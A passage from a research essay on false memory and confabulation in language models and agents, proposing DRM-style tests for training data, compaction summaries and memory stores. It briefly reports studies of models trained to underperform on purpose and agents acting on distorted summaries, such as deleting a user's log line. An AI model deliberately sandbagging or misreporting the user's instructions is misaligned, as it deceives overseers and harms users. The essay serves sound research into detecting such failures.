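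Recognising a text is also different from identifying the source of a fact. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) say in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* that language models often cannot identify the sources of their knowledge, although training can teach them to cite an identifier for each document. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to link sources to facts and facts to sources. This raised citation precision by up to 30 percentage points compared with adding an identifier to the end of each document. They also note that models can answer correctly and still invent the citation. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses one invented reference that seems to combine parts of several real ones. If a person remembered a fact correctly but attributed it to the wrong source, psychologists would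 call this a failure of source monitoring.

### Summarising the training data

Users most often ask for summaries, which are the hardest kind of answer to score. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 for detailed plot summaries of 25 classic books, sometimes with the full text in the prompt and sometimes from memory. Summaries written from the text usually won, though those written from memory did better in some comparisons for *Ulysses*, *The Count of Monte Cristo* and a few others. But the same two models judged the summaries and were told to say which was more complete, so a summary could have won because it included an invented event, such as a duel.

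Another drawback of famous books is that training data also contain other people's summaries of them, as *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges. A model may be able to describe a novel that was never in its training data, and a false detail may come from an inaccurate study guide.

Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, avoided both problems by inventing the material. They trained models on the diaries of up to 64,000 fictitious people. Each diary had one to eight entries built from randomly chosen details. They then asked for all of one person's entries in order, which amounts to free recall of training data. An answer counted as correct only if every entry was right and none were added. With 32,000 diarists, a model with 125 million weights got 92% of its answers right, while one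 with 70 million from another family got 22%. Models too small for the task produced a roughly random number of entries, so they left some out or made some up.

This is close to a DRM test, but the diaries had no theme. Nothing in them pointed to one particular missing entry, so the extra entries show that a model can invent training data, but not that association guides what it invents.

In other studies, researchers ask models about habits they acquired in training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a model known habits, such as bringing up tidal pools whatever the subject, then trained a small add-on that makes such copies describe their habits. Models of three sizes reported the right habit less than 10% of the time without the add-on, but with it the smallest did so 38% of the time and the largest 77%. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning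 to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, had used a similar method to make models summarise knowledge from their latest training as well.

These reports include false alarms. Two of the models that Shenoy and colleagues tested had learned to perform badly on purpose, and with the add-on attached, 33% of their answers mentioned a habit of this sort. But so did 16% of the answers from models that had learned other bad habits. Even a correct answer may not come from self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that what models say about their own conduct reflects AI assistants in general, which training text describes at length. A model with a typical habit could therefore describe it correctly by giving a generic answer.

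A scorer can also make the opposite mistake and penalise a good summary by counting every new word as a false memory. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) gives the example of a model that trained on recipes with poisonous ingredients and then mentioned a "poisonous plant guide". Those words were not in the data, but they describe it fairly well. The test questions have to be about something that the documents could easily have contained but did not.

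### A training version of the word-list test

An experimenter who writes the training documents knows what is in them. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes a method for generating documents in various styles about realistic but invented events, together with questions about them. To turn this kind of material into a DRM test, the experimenter has to leave out something any reader would expect to find.

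Suppose an invented newspaper, the *Tessel Gazette*, carries several reports of the wedding of Marta Ilves and Jonas Reeve. The reports describe the rings, the vows, the bouquet, the speeches and the harpist. The experimenter trains one copy of a model on versions of the reports that also mention a cake. A second copy is trained on the same reports, except that a sentence about the colour of the doors replaces the sentence about the cake. The experimenter asks both copies to list everything the *Gazette* reported about the wedding. In a separate conversation, the experimenter asks each copy whether the *Gazette* mentioned a cake, and allows "I don't know" as an answer.

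Comparing the two copies shows whether the model kept the information about the cake, but not why the second copy might report a cake. Most weddings have one, so a model with no information about this wedding might also report one. The experimenter therefore needs a third copy, trained on other articles from the *Gazette* but on nothing about this couple.

The test needs more than one wedding. With several hundred invented events, each copy of the model can be trained on a third of them with the expected item, a third without it, and none of the remaining third. Roediger and McDermott similarly rotated their lists across groups of students. The experimenter should choose each expected item by giving the original model the other details and asking, in many separate conversations, what else was probably there.

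Deleting the item means deleting its traces as well. If a report says that every guest had a slice, "cake" is a sensible inference, so it no longer works as a lure. The damaged copies that Liu and colleagues used show how well a model can restore something from what is left of it.

Spens and Burgess had no such controls in their experiment with Bartlett's story, since they did not train any copy of their model on a version that included the likely additions.

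### Reading the results

The figures in this table are invented. They show how often each copy might say that the *Gazette* mentioned the expected item, averaged over many events.

| Pattern | Item in the documents | Item left out | No documents on the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful retention | 85% | 5% | 20% |
| Plausible guessing | 22% | 20% | 20% |
| Associative completion | 65% | 60% | 20% |
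| Retention with some completion | 90% | 45% | 20% |

Two subtractions tell the patterns apart:

retention = rate with the item − rate with the item left out

lure effect = rate with the item left out − rate with no documents

With faithful retention, the two results are 80 and −15 points. The lure effect is negative because the documents let the model rule out a cake it would otherwise have guessed. With plausible guessing, the results are 2 and 0, because the documents make almost no difference and the model answers from its general knowledge of weddings. With associative completion, they are 5 and 40. The model reports the cake far more often after reading about the rings and the bouquet, and whether the reports included a cake makes little difference.

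In the last row, the results are 45 and 25 points. The model kept a good deal of information about the item but still filled it in for many events that lacked it. A test without the copy that contained the item would not show this, because it would measure only the lure effect.

A lure effect of 40 points could come from a general bias towards saying yes. The copies that read about Marta and Jonas find the names familiar, and familiarity might make them more likely to say yes to any question. To check for this, the experimenter should also ask about something unrelated to the wedding, such as a fire engine. If reports of a fire engine also rise from 2% to 42%, the effect comes from this bias rather than from the wedding theme. The experimenter could also vary the number of related details. If association is responsible, twelve details about the wedding should produce more false reports of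 a cake than two, as longer lists produce more false memories in people.

A harder problem is that the model might reasonably infer that there was a cake, since a wedding with a harpist and a bouquet was probably lavish, and lavish weddings have cakes. To separate inference from false report, the experimenter can ask two questions: "Was there probably a cake?" and "Did the *Gazette* mention a cake?" A model that answers yes to the first and no or "I don't know" to the second has inferred a cake without misreporting the documents. If it answers yes to both, the experimenter can ask it to quote the sentence. If it then quotes one about a three-tiered lemon cake, it has made up a passage as well as the word "cake".

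The experimenter can also directly compare the probability that each copy assigns to the sentence about the cake, as Banaei and colleagues did with whole documents. If the first copy assigns it a much higher probability than the second does, yet both answer yes equally often when asked, the weights would hold information that is not reflected in the answers. That would be a failure of retrieval, which is impossible according to the shared-weights form of the conceptual-storage objection.

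### How much training the test needs

A model that has learned nothing from the documents will show the guessing pattern however it stores information. The reports therefore need some details that nobody would guess, such as the harpist. The experimenter can draw a conclusion about the cake only if the copies that read about the harpist say there was one more often than the copy that did not.

A single exposure would probably be too little, since it left only a faint trace in OLMo 2 1B. Even with many exposures, a small model may not learn enough. Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted facts about fictional subjects as often as needed to reach a set level of learning, but their model, which was about the same size, still answered only 25% of the questions correctly at the end. Combining experiments can keep the cost down. They ran ten in one training run by changing 1.8% of the data, with little effect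 on the model's general performance. The later training that turns a model into a chatbot should not erase the result, since 89% of the average effect that Banaei and colleagues measured survived it.

The smaller the effect, the more events the experimenter needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 60%, the experimenter needs about 25 events in each condition, compared with about 290 for a rise from 20% to 30%.

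Running the test at several levels of exposure could help distinguish between the explanations. If the model learns the theme of an event first and the exact details later, the lure effect should grow over the first few exposures and then shrink. If it adds up similarities to everything it has stored, false reports of the cake could keep increasing with more exposure to the rings and the bouquet. Wording may also matter, since repeating one report exactly should favour word-for-word memory, while many differently worded reports should favour memory for the theme.

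If a model's copies had clearly learned the unguessable details, the test could settle whether that model reconstructs its training data by association. The claim that it does would be wrong if, at every level of exposure, the copies reported the missing items no more often than a copy trained on no documents about the event. The claim would be right if they reported the missing items more often than that copy, if the rate rose with the number of related details while the rate for fire engines did not, and if they attributed the items to the *Gazette* when they were free to say that they didn't know.

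## Whether the method can test what a model says it said earlier

A conversation is easier to check than a training corpus. If a model claims that it recommended a certain hotel last Monday, anyone with the transcript can check whether it did. The model may have access to the whole transcript, a summary, or a few notes retrieved by a search, and how to interpret a wrong answer depends on which of these it had.

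A model shows a lure effect only if it reports something nobody said because it fits with what was said. Most existing tests instead measure whether a model fails to recall something that was said, credits one speaker with the other's words, or agrees with a user who misdescribes the conversation.

### With the transcript still in view

While the conversation is in the context window, the model can look up its earlier words as it would look up a word list in the prompt. It doesn't have to reconstruct missing text, so associations between words can affect its answer only by interfering with the look-up.

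But a transcript does not show where the words in the model's turn came from, because developers can write part of a model's reply themselves. In an experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in the reply with a random word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models typically called it an accident.

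Lindsey then repeated the exchange with one change. While the model processed the original sentence, before the forced reply, Lindsey added the pattern of internal activity that the model shows when it is about to talk about bread. Claude Opus 4.1 now disowned the word less often and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

The experiment used 50 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a forced word, and two controls. Lindsey added no pattern in one control and the pattern for a different word in the other. The effect was largest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, even when measured against whichever control produced fewer denials. Adding the "bread" pattern later, while the model processed the question about its intention, had no similar effect. So the model seems to use its own activity from before the reply when it judges whether a word was its own.

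This looks a lot like the error in activation-monitoring theory, in which people mistake a word that is active in memory for one they heard. But "bread" was in the transcript, so the model was wrong only about where the word came from. The experimenter also activated the concept directly, whereas in a DRM test the related words activate it.

In another experiment, Lindsey added the pattern for an unrelated word while the models read a sentence. The models could often name that word when asked what they were thinking about and still copy the sentence exactly. This suggests that a concept can be active without appearing in a model's report of the text. A closer test of the lure effect would have the model write a reply about flour, ovens and yeast, then ask it whether the reply had mentioned bread.

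*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six open models from Google and Meta on pairs of related words from 36 DRM lists. The models either saw a full pair and copied the second word, or saw only the first word and supplied a second one. The models were then asked whether the second word had come from the user or from themselves.

When the question came within the same trial, the models recognised their own words every time. When they went through 10 or 20 pairs first and received no feedback, they correctly attributed 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, which is worse than guessing. Most had a d′ near zero, so they could hardly tell the two apart, and they tended to attribute words to the user. Llama 3.3 70B did much better, with a d′ of 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20. The words should all have been in the context window,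 but the researchers left its length at the software's default. If a conversation exceeded that limit, the earliest pairs would no longer have been available to the model.

These errors are mix-ups between speakers, and association does not seem to cause them. Each extra point of relatedness, on a 100-point scale, multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.01. The researchers call this negligible, although a 50-point increase would multiply the odds by about 1.6. Humans show the opposite effect, misattributing related words more easily.

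### When a summary replaces the transcript

According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), most current agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) rely on compaction. After compaction, OpenAI's coding agent Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

After compaction, the model works from a summary of the earlier conversation, so it can fill gaps by association either when writing the summary or when answering from it.

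Compaction mostly loses information. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), it removes 90% to 99% of the tokens, and what survives can differ from run to run. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) adds that exact numbers and exceptions to rules tend to be lost first.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes one such loss. A model kept a running summary about a user, including the user's favourite skincare brand. As the summary grew, that line moved towards the end, where the software cut whatever exceeded the word limit. By session 50, the only remaining line about skincare concerned the user's niece. This is an omission, but a later question about the user's skincare might well bring up the line about the niece instead.

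Additions are harder to find because, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out, nobody can detect such errors from the compacted context alone. The best count comes from Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*. They ran an agent on 90 tasks in simulated apps, three times each, and examined 26,881 entries from 667 summaries. An automated judge checked whether each entry had a source in the apps' output or the previous summary.

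| Section of the summary | Entries | No source found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

These percentages are not rates of false memory. An entry that correctly restated a user's request could still count as unsupported, because the user's instructions did not count as a source. The judge was also strict, so the percentages are upper bounds. Min and Chen found that unsupported entries were correct almost as often as supported ones (90.6% versus 92.2%).

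Still, the unsupported entries caused failures. In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, the action that made the run fail carried out a specific entry in the summary. In 15 of these runs, the summary had changed the meaning of an instruction. In one task, the user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary turned this into a decision to leave meditation out, so the agent deleted the line instead of marking it "no".

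Another five runs look more like lure errors. Their summaries included an instruction, absent from the task, to report a result. Many tasks end with a report, so the model may have filled in the usual ending. But Min and Chen did not set out to test this, had not predicted the additions, and did not compare them with what the model would write about a task it had never seen.

Compaction instructions may encourage such additions. Min and Chen collected 29 sets of instructions from widely used agents, and 18 of them call for the decisions made. The set printed in *RECAP* (2026) calls for "key decisions made" and clear next steps. A model that has to fill in a "Decisions" heading may supply the decision that such a conversation would normally contain.

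### A word-list test on an agent that rewrites its memory

Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, ran a DRM test under conditions close to compaction. The agent, Claude Opus 5.5, went through ten simulated days of conversation. Each night it rewrote a text memory from the day's transcript, and the next day it had only that memory. On the eleventh day, some word lists came up in ordinary conversation. Zou tested the agent that evening and again after another night's rewriting.

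In pilot runs, the model named the missing words of the classic lists, so Zou built new lists from a different set of word associations. This is evidence that the published lists are unsafe to use with current models. With the new lists, the agent never labeled the missing word as studied in any of the ten conditions, each of which had three conversation histories.

Zou's explanation, that a word never written to memory cannot be read back from it, is incomplete. The nightly rewriting could have added the missing word, or the model could have supplied it when working from a vague note. The memory probably kept the lists nearly intact. It had room for more than 100,000 tokens, and the agent could still recall 93% to 100% of another list in order. With that much detail, the agent had little need to rely on the theme. A harder test would shrink the memory until the studied words began to disappear.

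The main experiment gives some idea of which errors survive when the agent summarises a transcript. Zou corrupted the transcripts before the agent summarised them, either with passages from *Moby-Dick* or with plausible wrong details. One run of each type was checked, at a corruption rate of 40%. After the *Moby-Dick* passages, the agent's memory contained no text from the novel and 112 notes that something looked corrupted. After the wrong details, it contained one such note. When at least one correct copy of an answer remained alongside corrupted ones, the agent answered 79% of questions correctly after the *Moby-Dick* passages and 40% after the wrong details.

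Material that fits the conversation gets into the agent's memory more easily than material that doesn't, and a lure would depend on the same effect. But the experimenter supplied the false details here, so the result isn't evidence that the agent would have come up with them by itself. People make a similar error when they hear a wrong detail after an event and later report it as part of the event.

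### Searching an outside store

When a model's notes are kept in an outside store, it retrieves only those closest in meaning to the question. If a subject never came up, the search can still return notes on similar subjects, and the model may treat them as confirmation that it did.

*eMEM* (2026) includes a small DRM-style test of an agent that remembers what it has seen in different rooms. The experimenters picked four objects found in only one room, added a similar object that was not there (the lure), and asked the agent to verify each. The agent got full marks on 52 of 60 trials (86.7%). The score does not separate trials where it accepted the lure from trials where it missed a real object, so there is no lure rate to compare with people's.

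Chen, Niu and colleagues' *HaluMem* (2025) is a much larger test that checks both what memory systems store and what they answer. Its smaller version has about 30,000 rounds of conversation with 20 invented users. In some rounds, the assistant mentions something false but similar to the truth, and the user does not confirm it. In one example, the assistant names Linda and Mark as the friends who supported the user, when the friends were Linda and Joseph. A system that stores "Mark" has recorded the assistant's mistake as a fact about the user.

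The results look worse when we treat a stored fact as a hit and a stored falsehood as a false alarm:

| Memory system | True facts stored | Assistant's false statements stored | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74% | 55% | 0.5 |
| Mem0 | 43% | 43% | 0.0 |
| Supermemory | 42% | 48% | −0.2 |
| Memobase | 15% | 19% | −0.2 |

Memobase stored false statements least often, but only because it stores so little. Three of the four systems stored the assistant's false statements about as readily as the true facts, or more readily. The d′ values are rough, since the scoring may have been stricter for true facts than for false ones. The false names were in the transcript for the systems to copy, so these errors are failures to keep track of who said what.

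Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, found something closer to reconstruction when they examined 400 notes that models had written from long conversations. Roughly a fifth remained unsupported after a search of the earlier conversation for evidence. Some joined true facts with a connection that nobody had stated. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" may be false even if the user moved and got a new job. Others described a plan as something that had already happened. Automated checkers missed 59% to 89% of the unsupported notes, depending on the model and method.

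A new job is a common reason for moving, so association could explain this connection. It also resembles the false pairings of names and places that models accept in long contexts. But Liu and Zhao did not choose the likely false connection in advance, and they had no matching conversations that left out the job or the move. The notes show that memory systems add meaning, but not how much of it comes from the theme.

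A model may also confirm a false memory simply because it agrees with the user. For *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that presuppose plausible but false versions of a user's memories. Scores range from 0, if the model always accepted the false version, to 100, if it always resisted. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 with no memory system and between 22 and 27 with each of four memory systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 26 even without one. A model that has no record of the user and still confirms a false memory is relying on the user's claim. With a memory system, related notes might make the false version more convincing, but the test can't show that the model would have produced that version itself, because the user has already supplied it.

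Standard tests of long-conversation recall come close to what is needed. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes LongMemEval, which has 500 questions about past conversations, including some about things the user never mentioned, which the model should decline to answer. A DRM version would ask about the unmentioned thing that the rest of the conversation most strongly suggests, and would include a comparison to show how often the model would guess it anyway.

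### A camping trip without sleeping bags

Suppose a user and a model plan a camping trip. Over a long conversation they decide to take a tent, a gas stove, a water filter, head torches, a first-aid kit, a map, folding chairs, mugs, matches, rain jackets, a cool box and insect repellent. They never discuss sleeping bags. The software compacts the conversation, and the user later asks, "What did we decide to take?"

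The experimenter can choose the missing item as in the wedding test, by asking the model what else the campers probably packed. The experimenter should also run a version of the session in which sleeping bags replace an item such as the cool box. Otherwise, a model that never reports sleeping bags might just have lost track of the whole conversation.

The tester should ask the open question first, because "Did we decide on sleeping bags?" suggests the answer. The tester can then ask that direct question in a separate copy of the conversation, allowing "I have no record of that" as an answer. In another copy, the tester can make a false claim, such as "I'm glad we settled on the sleeping bags." If the model accepts the claim but never mentions sleeping bags unprompted, it is agreeing with the user.

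Each session then runs under four conditions. There is a precedent for this in *Recalling Too Well* (2026), which put the same questions to models with no context, with the full chat history, and with notes from three memory systems. Its subject was agreement with users, but the arrangement works here too. The following numbers are invented, and give the share of sessions in which the model reports each item as decided when asked directly:

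| What the model has | Items they chose | Sleeping bags, never discussed | A printer, never discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 98% | 1% | 0% |
| Summary | 70% | 24% | 1% |
| Outside store | 75% | 12% | 1% |
| No session | 8% | 9% | 0% |

The lure effect is the figure for sleeping bags minus the 9% for models that had no session to remember. It is 15 points with the summary and −8 points with the full transcript, which shows that nobody mentioned sleeping bags. The 3-point effect with the store could easily be due to chance. The printer column shows that the summary did not simply make the model more likely to say yes to everything.

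The experimenter can also test memory for who said what. The model proposes half the items and the user proposes the other half, and then the experimenter asks the model, "Which of these did you suggest?" A model that claims to have suggested sleeping bags has misreported its own words. If it credits the user instead, that may only reflect the habit that Ranjan and colleagues found, so the experimenter needs to compare that answer with the model's attributions for the real items.

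### Whether the error entered in the summary or in the answer

With a readable summary, the first step is to see whether it lists sleeping bags as decided. Let w be the share of summaries that do. Let a be the rate of false reports from those summaries and b the rate from the rest. Then

all false reports = w × a + (1 − w) × b

The same 24% can come about in quite different ways, as two invented cases show:

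| | Error mostly in the summary | Error mostly in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries listing sleeping bags (w) | 20% | 2% |
| False reports from these (a) | 90% | 90% |
| False reports from the others (b) | 7.5% | 22.7% |
| All false reports | 24% | 24% |

In the left-hand case, models whose summaries don't mention sleeping bags report them about as often as models with no session, so the error enters when the model writes the summary. In the right-hand case, almost none of the summaries mention sleeping bags, and the model adds them when it answers.

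This kind of comparison can mislead, because the sessions whose summaries contain the error may also be the ones where the missing item was easiest to guess. The experimenter should therefore edit the summaries. If deleting the error brings false reports down to the no-session rate, the error was causing them. Adding it to clean summaries should make false reports rise. The experimenter can't edit summaries in OpenAI's encrypted format, and would have to compare the model's answers with those it gives from a readable summary instead.

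Next steps, which compaction instructions often ask for, need their own category. If a summary correctly lists "decide on sleeping bags" as a next step and the model later reports that the matter is settled, the model introduced the error when it answered. Each compaction also needs checking separately. In Min and Chen's count, only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and to-dos in one summary reappeared in the next, but each new summary contained about four.

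For the outside store, the experimenter should save the notes as well as the search results. If a note lists sleeping bags, the error occurred when the note was written. If no note contains the error, the experimenter can give the model all of them instead of the few that the search returned. If the false report then disappears, it depended on what the search left out. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) uses a related comparison, in which the same model answers each question with and without its retrieved notes.

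Existing evidence suggests that the writing of memories deserves the most attention. *MemGuard* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the mistakes of memory systems on LoCoMo, a test built from long conversations between two people. The paper traced 97.7% of the errors to what the system had stored when the conversation could not answer the question, and 63.8% to the search when it could. But the method assigns each error to the earliest step that failed. An error that starts with a doubtful stored note therefore counts as a writing error, even if a more careful model would have declined to rely on the note.

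Asking the model where it went wrong can't replace these checks. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports a test with 247 wrong answers whose cause the experimenters knew, mostly because they had planted an error. Without feedback, models judged about a third of these answers to be correct. When told that an answer was wrong, they tended to blame the answering step at first, and the writing step became their most common diagnosis only in the fifth round. They found the source of a distorted memory 57% of the time.

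It is better to let the model check what it said. *You don't need long context* (2026) suggests keeping every message on file and giving the agent a tool to read selected parts. An experimenter could offer this tool after the model has reported the sleeping bags. If the model searches the file and withdraws the claim, it could have avoided the error by looking first. If it finds only the tent in the file but repeats the claim, access to the record was not enough to correct the error.

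### How many conversations it would take

The experimenter needs about 95 different sessions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 9% to 24%. Detecting a rise from 9% to 12%, like the one for the outside store, would take more than 1,600. The sessions should cover many subjects and, as in the wedding test, vary in the number of related details, say from three decisions to twelve. That comparison works only if the summaries lose about as much detail from the short sessions as from the long ones.

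A higher rate of false reports from clean summaries, which don't contain the false decision, would show that a model reconstructs its earlier conversation by association. The increase should grow with the number of related decisions and persist when the model is free to say that it has no record. False reports about the printer should not increase. If the extra reports come only from summaries that already contain the false decision, the model is reading its record correctly when it answers. The reconstruction then happened when the summary was written, with the whole transcript in view, so lost words can't explain it. If false reports stay at the no-session rate even when the summaries have lost many of the real decisions, the claim that the model reconstructs by association is wrong for it and for that method of compaction.

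## Whether reporting a missing word is the same thing as confabulating a summary

Suppose that in the camping test, a model working from a summary keeps reporting sleeping bags that nobody discussed. Even a clear lure effect like this would not alone show that the model confabulates, or that it would also invent details in its summaries of books and meetings. Doctors, philosophers and machine-learning researchers use "confabulation" for different failures, and some patients who confabulate severely make few errors on word lists.

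### Patients who confabulate

Doctors first used the term "confabulation" in the early 1900s for patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, collects later medical definitions, most of which require a false report and no intent to deceive. Clinicians also distinguish provoked confabulations, which patients produce in answer to questions, from spontaneous ones. Caetano, Pinho and colleagues (2023), in *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, put lure errors in a separate category because healthy people often make them.

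In *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996) studied 16 patients with severe amnesia to find out whether the two kinds of confabulation occur together. They counted patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had acted on an invented memory, and six had. One of the six, a 58-year-old woman whose children were all adults, packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because she believed that her little boy had not eaten yet and that she had to look after him.

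The researchers measured provoked confabulation by counting the wrong words that patients produced when recalling a word list. The woman with the suitcase produced none, while a 42-year-old patient who never confabulated in conversation produced 37. Two of the six spontaneous confabulators made no more of these errors than healthy people do, while several other patients made many. Spontaneous and provoked confabulation can therefore each occur without the other, which neurologists call a double dissociation. Schnider and colleagues concluded that they are separate disorders.

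The two problems also had different correlates. Patients who produced more wrong words tended to recall more right ones after a delay (a correlation of .76), perhaps because they searched a poor memory harder. Spontaneous confabulators had trouble telling when they had seen something. In one test, patients said which pictures in a series had come up before, then did the same an hour later with a second series, ignoring the first. Between the two series, false alarms rose more in each of the five spontaneous confabulators who took the test than in any other patient or healthy control.

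This study had only 16 patients and did not use a DRM list, but it is still a reason to be cautious about treating wrong words on a list as a mild form of confabulation.

Schacter, Verfaellie and Pradere (1996), in *The Neuropsychology of Memory Illusions*, did use the 1995 lists. They tested 12 amnesic patients, half of them with Korsakoff's syndrome, and 12 controls of similar age and education. These are the recognition results:

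| Share of words called "old" | Amnesic patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Studied words | 50% | 84% |
| Ordinary words from unstudied lists | 34% | 18% |
| Lures of studied lists | 59% | 86% |
| Lures of unstudied lists | 43% | 29% |

The lure effect was 16 points for the patients and 57 for the controls. Schacter and colleagues suggest that the patients were misled less because lure errors depend on the same information about meaning that helps people recognise the real words, and the patients had kept little of it.

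The effect in d′, calculated from these averages, is about 1.6 for the controls and 0.4 for the patients. The Syracuse model with its list in view also scored about 0.4, but it recognised every studied word, while the patients recognised half. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* suggests that larger models resist lures because they encode text more reliably than human short-term memory does. That may be right for a list in the context window, but a small lure effect can equally come from a very poor memory, so reports of one should include the hit rate.

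In free recall, the patients differed from the controls more in their other mistakes than in how often they produced the lure. They produced it for 29% of lists, close to the controls' 33%, although they recalled only 27% of the studied words, compared with the controls' 52%. They also produced more than twice as many other wrong words per list, and 30% of these belonged with lists they had heard earlier, compared with 2% for the controls. A tester who counted only lures would miss that the patients mixed up lists, or that a model mixed up two conversations.

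Unlike these two studies, *When true memory availability promotes false memory* (Ciaramelli, Ghetti and colleagues, 2006) gave the DRM test to patients chosen because they confabulate. Five such patients, nine other amnesic patients and 14 controls studied eight lists and recalled each one straight away. In one condition, the recognition test came after all eight lists. In the other, a six-word recognition test followed each list, which made the studied words easier for all groups to recognise.

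The controls used the better memory to reject more lures. The amnesic patients who did not confabulate accepted lures about as often as before, and the confabulators accepted more. In free recall, however, both the confabulators and the other patients produced fewer lures than the controls. The confabulators did produce more words unrelated to any list than the controls and the amnesic patients without frontal-lobe damage. So whether confabulators look unusually prone to lures depends on the form of the test, and with five patients even that pattern is uncertain.

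*What are confabulators' memories made of?* (Ciaramelli and Ghetti, 2007) compared five confabulators with seven other patients and 12 controls, asking them to explain what they remembered about words they recognised. The confabulators' memories were unusual in that they were mostly of events from their own lives that the word had brought to mind, rather than of studying the word. A similar question would be useful with a model that claims to remember the missing word "sleep". If the model describes something from another conversation, its error has a different source than if it cites the other words on the list.

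Lure errors also don't rise with other false memories in people without such brain injuries. Caetano and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of people with a history of substance abuse. All but one of the studies that counted critical lures found no significant difference between these people and healthy people. But most of the studies that counted false memories of other words or events found more of them in the people with a history of substance abuse.

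### Misremembering and confabulating

The philosopher Sarah Robins argues that a DRM error is misremembering, not confabulation. Michaelian (2016) describes this view in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* before criticising it. On Robins's view, a person who reports the missing word "sleep" has kept information about the list and used it to produce an inaccurate report, whereas a person who confabulates has kept nothing from the event described. The difference resembles the one between an illusion, in which we see a real thing wrongly, and a hallucination, in which we see something that isn't there.

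The lure effect can help distinguish misremembering from confabulation. If a model reports "sleep" more often after the sleep list than after the needle list, the list must have influenced its answer. On Robins's view, a positive lure effect is therefore evidence of misremembering rather than pure confabulation. Qwen2 7B's lure effect was about zero, so by this standard its behavior looks more like confabulation, unless it just tended to answer "old" regardless of the word.

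*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger lure effect. Hybrid models combine attention, which can go back to earlier tokens, with recurrent layers, which fold the text into a running state of fixed size. In the "rec-only" condition, where only the recurrent state carries information about the list, the experimenters asked whether an exact word had been on a list of eight to ten words. Four models wrongly said yes to between 45% and 99% of absent words that fitted the list's theme. Three of the four said yes to at most 10% of absent words that did not fit, so the theme raised their rates by at least 35 percentage points. The other model accepted unrelated words more readily, which makes its errors harder to attribute to association.

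Each run used 100 such lists based on Roediger and McDermott's norms. The published norms contain only a few dozen lists, so the same lures must have come up repeatedly, and the models' training data may have included text about them. Even so, the models retained the theme of the list and gave a wrong answer that fitted it, which is hard to describe as invention from nothing.

Michaelian objects that people who confabulate often keep some information too. A patient may correctly remember talking to his wife yesterday but invent the subject and the place. Remembering that fragment correctly does not make the rest ordinary misremembering. Another patient, known as SD, said he had won a running race the day before and received a piece of meat, which somebody put on his right knee. SD had been a runner and had once injured that knee in a race.

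Michaelian proposes defining misremembering as an occasional failure of a reliable process, and confabulation as the output of an unreliable one. A reliable process tends to produce mostly accurate memories under normal conditions. By this definition, a DRM score alone cannot show whether a model is misremembering or confabulating, because researchers choose the word lists to cause errors. A tester would also need to know how often the same model is right about ordinary material.

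Under this definition, a confabulation can be true. A model that has lost most of a novel might guess that the book contains a duel and be right, and checking the summary against the book would not reveal the guess. The unsupported entries that Min and Chen found in agents' summaries were correct almost as often as the supported ones, so the difficulty is practical as well as philosophical.

Bernecker agrees that confabulations can be true but defines them by their causes. For him, a report counts as remembering only if it would have been different if the person's original experience had been different. In one of his examples, Jane is severely depressed, and her memory turns every friendly meeting into an unfriendly one. Jennifer really was unfriendly to her, so Jane's apparent memory of their meeting is accurate. But she would have had the same apparent memory if Jennifer had been kind,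 so she does not count as remembering the meeting.

Bernecker concedes that this condition is hard to check in a patient, because nobody can give the patient a different past. With a language model, an experimenter can come close by rerunning the same model on a different text. In the case of the duel, the experimenter would delete it from the novel, along with everything that refers to it, and ask for another summary.

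Whether a report of the lure meets the condition depends on whether the thing remembered is the list or the word. If the experimenter replaces the sleep list with the needle list, the model stops reporting "sleep", so the report depends on the list. If the experimenter instead adds "sleep" to the sleep list, the model may report it as often as before, in which case the report does not depend on whether the word was there. The two subtractions in the wedding test measure these two kinds of dependence, and a tester can give both figures without deciding which philosopher is right.

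### Wrong answers that vary and wrong answers that repeat

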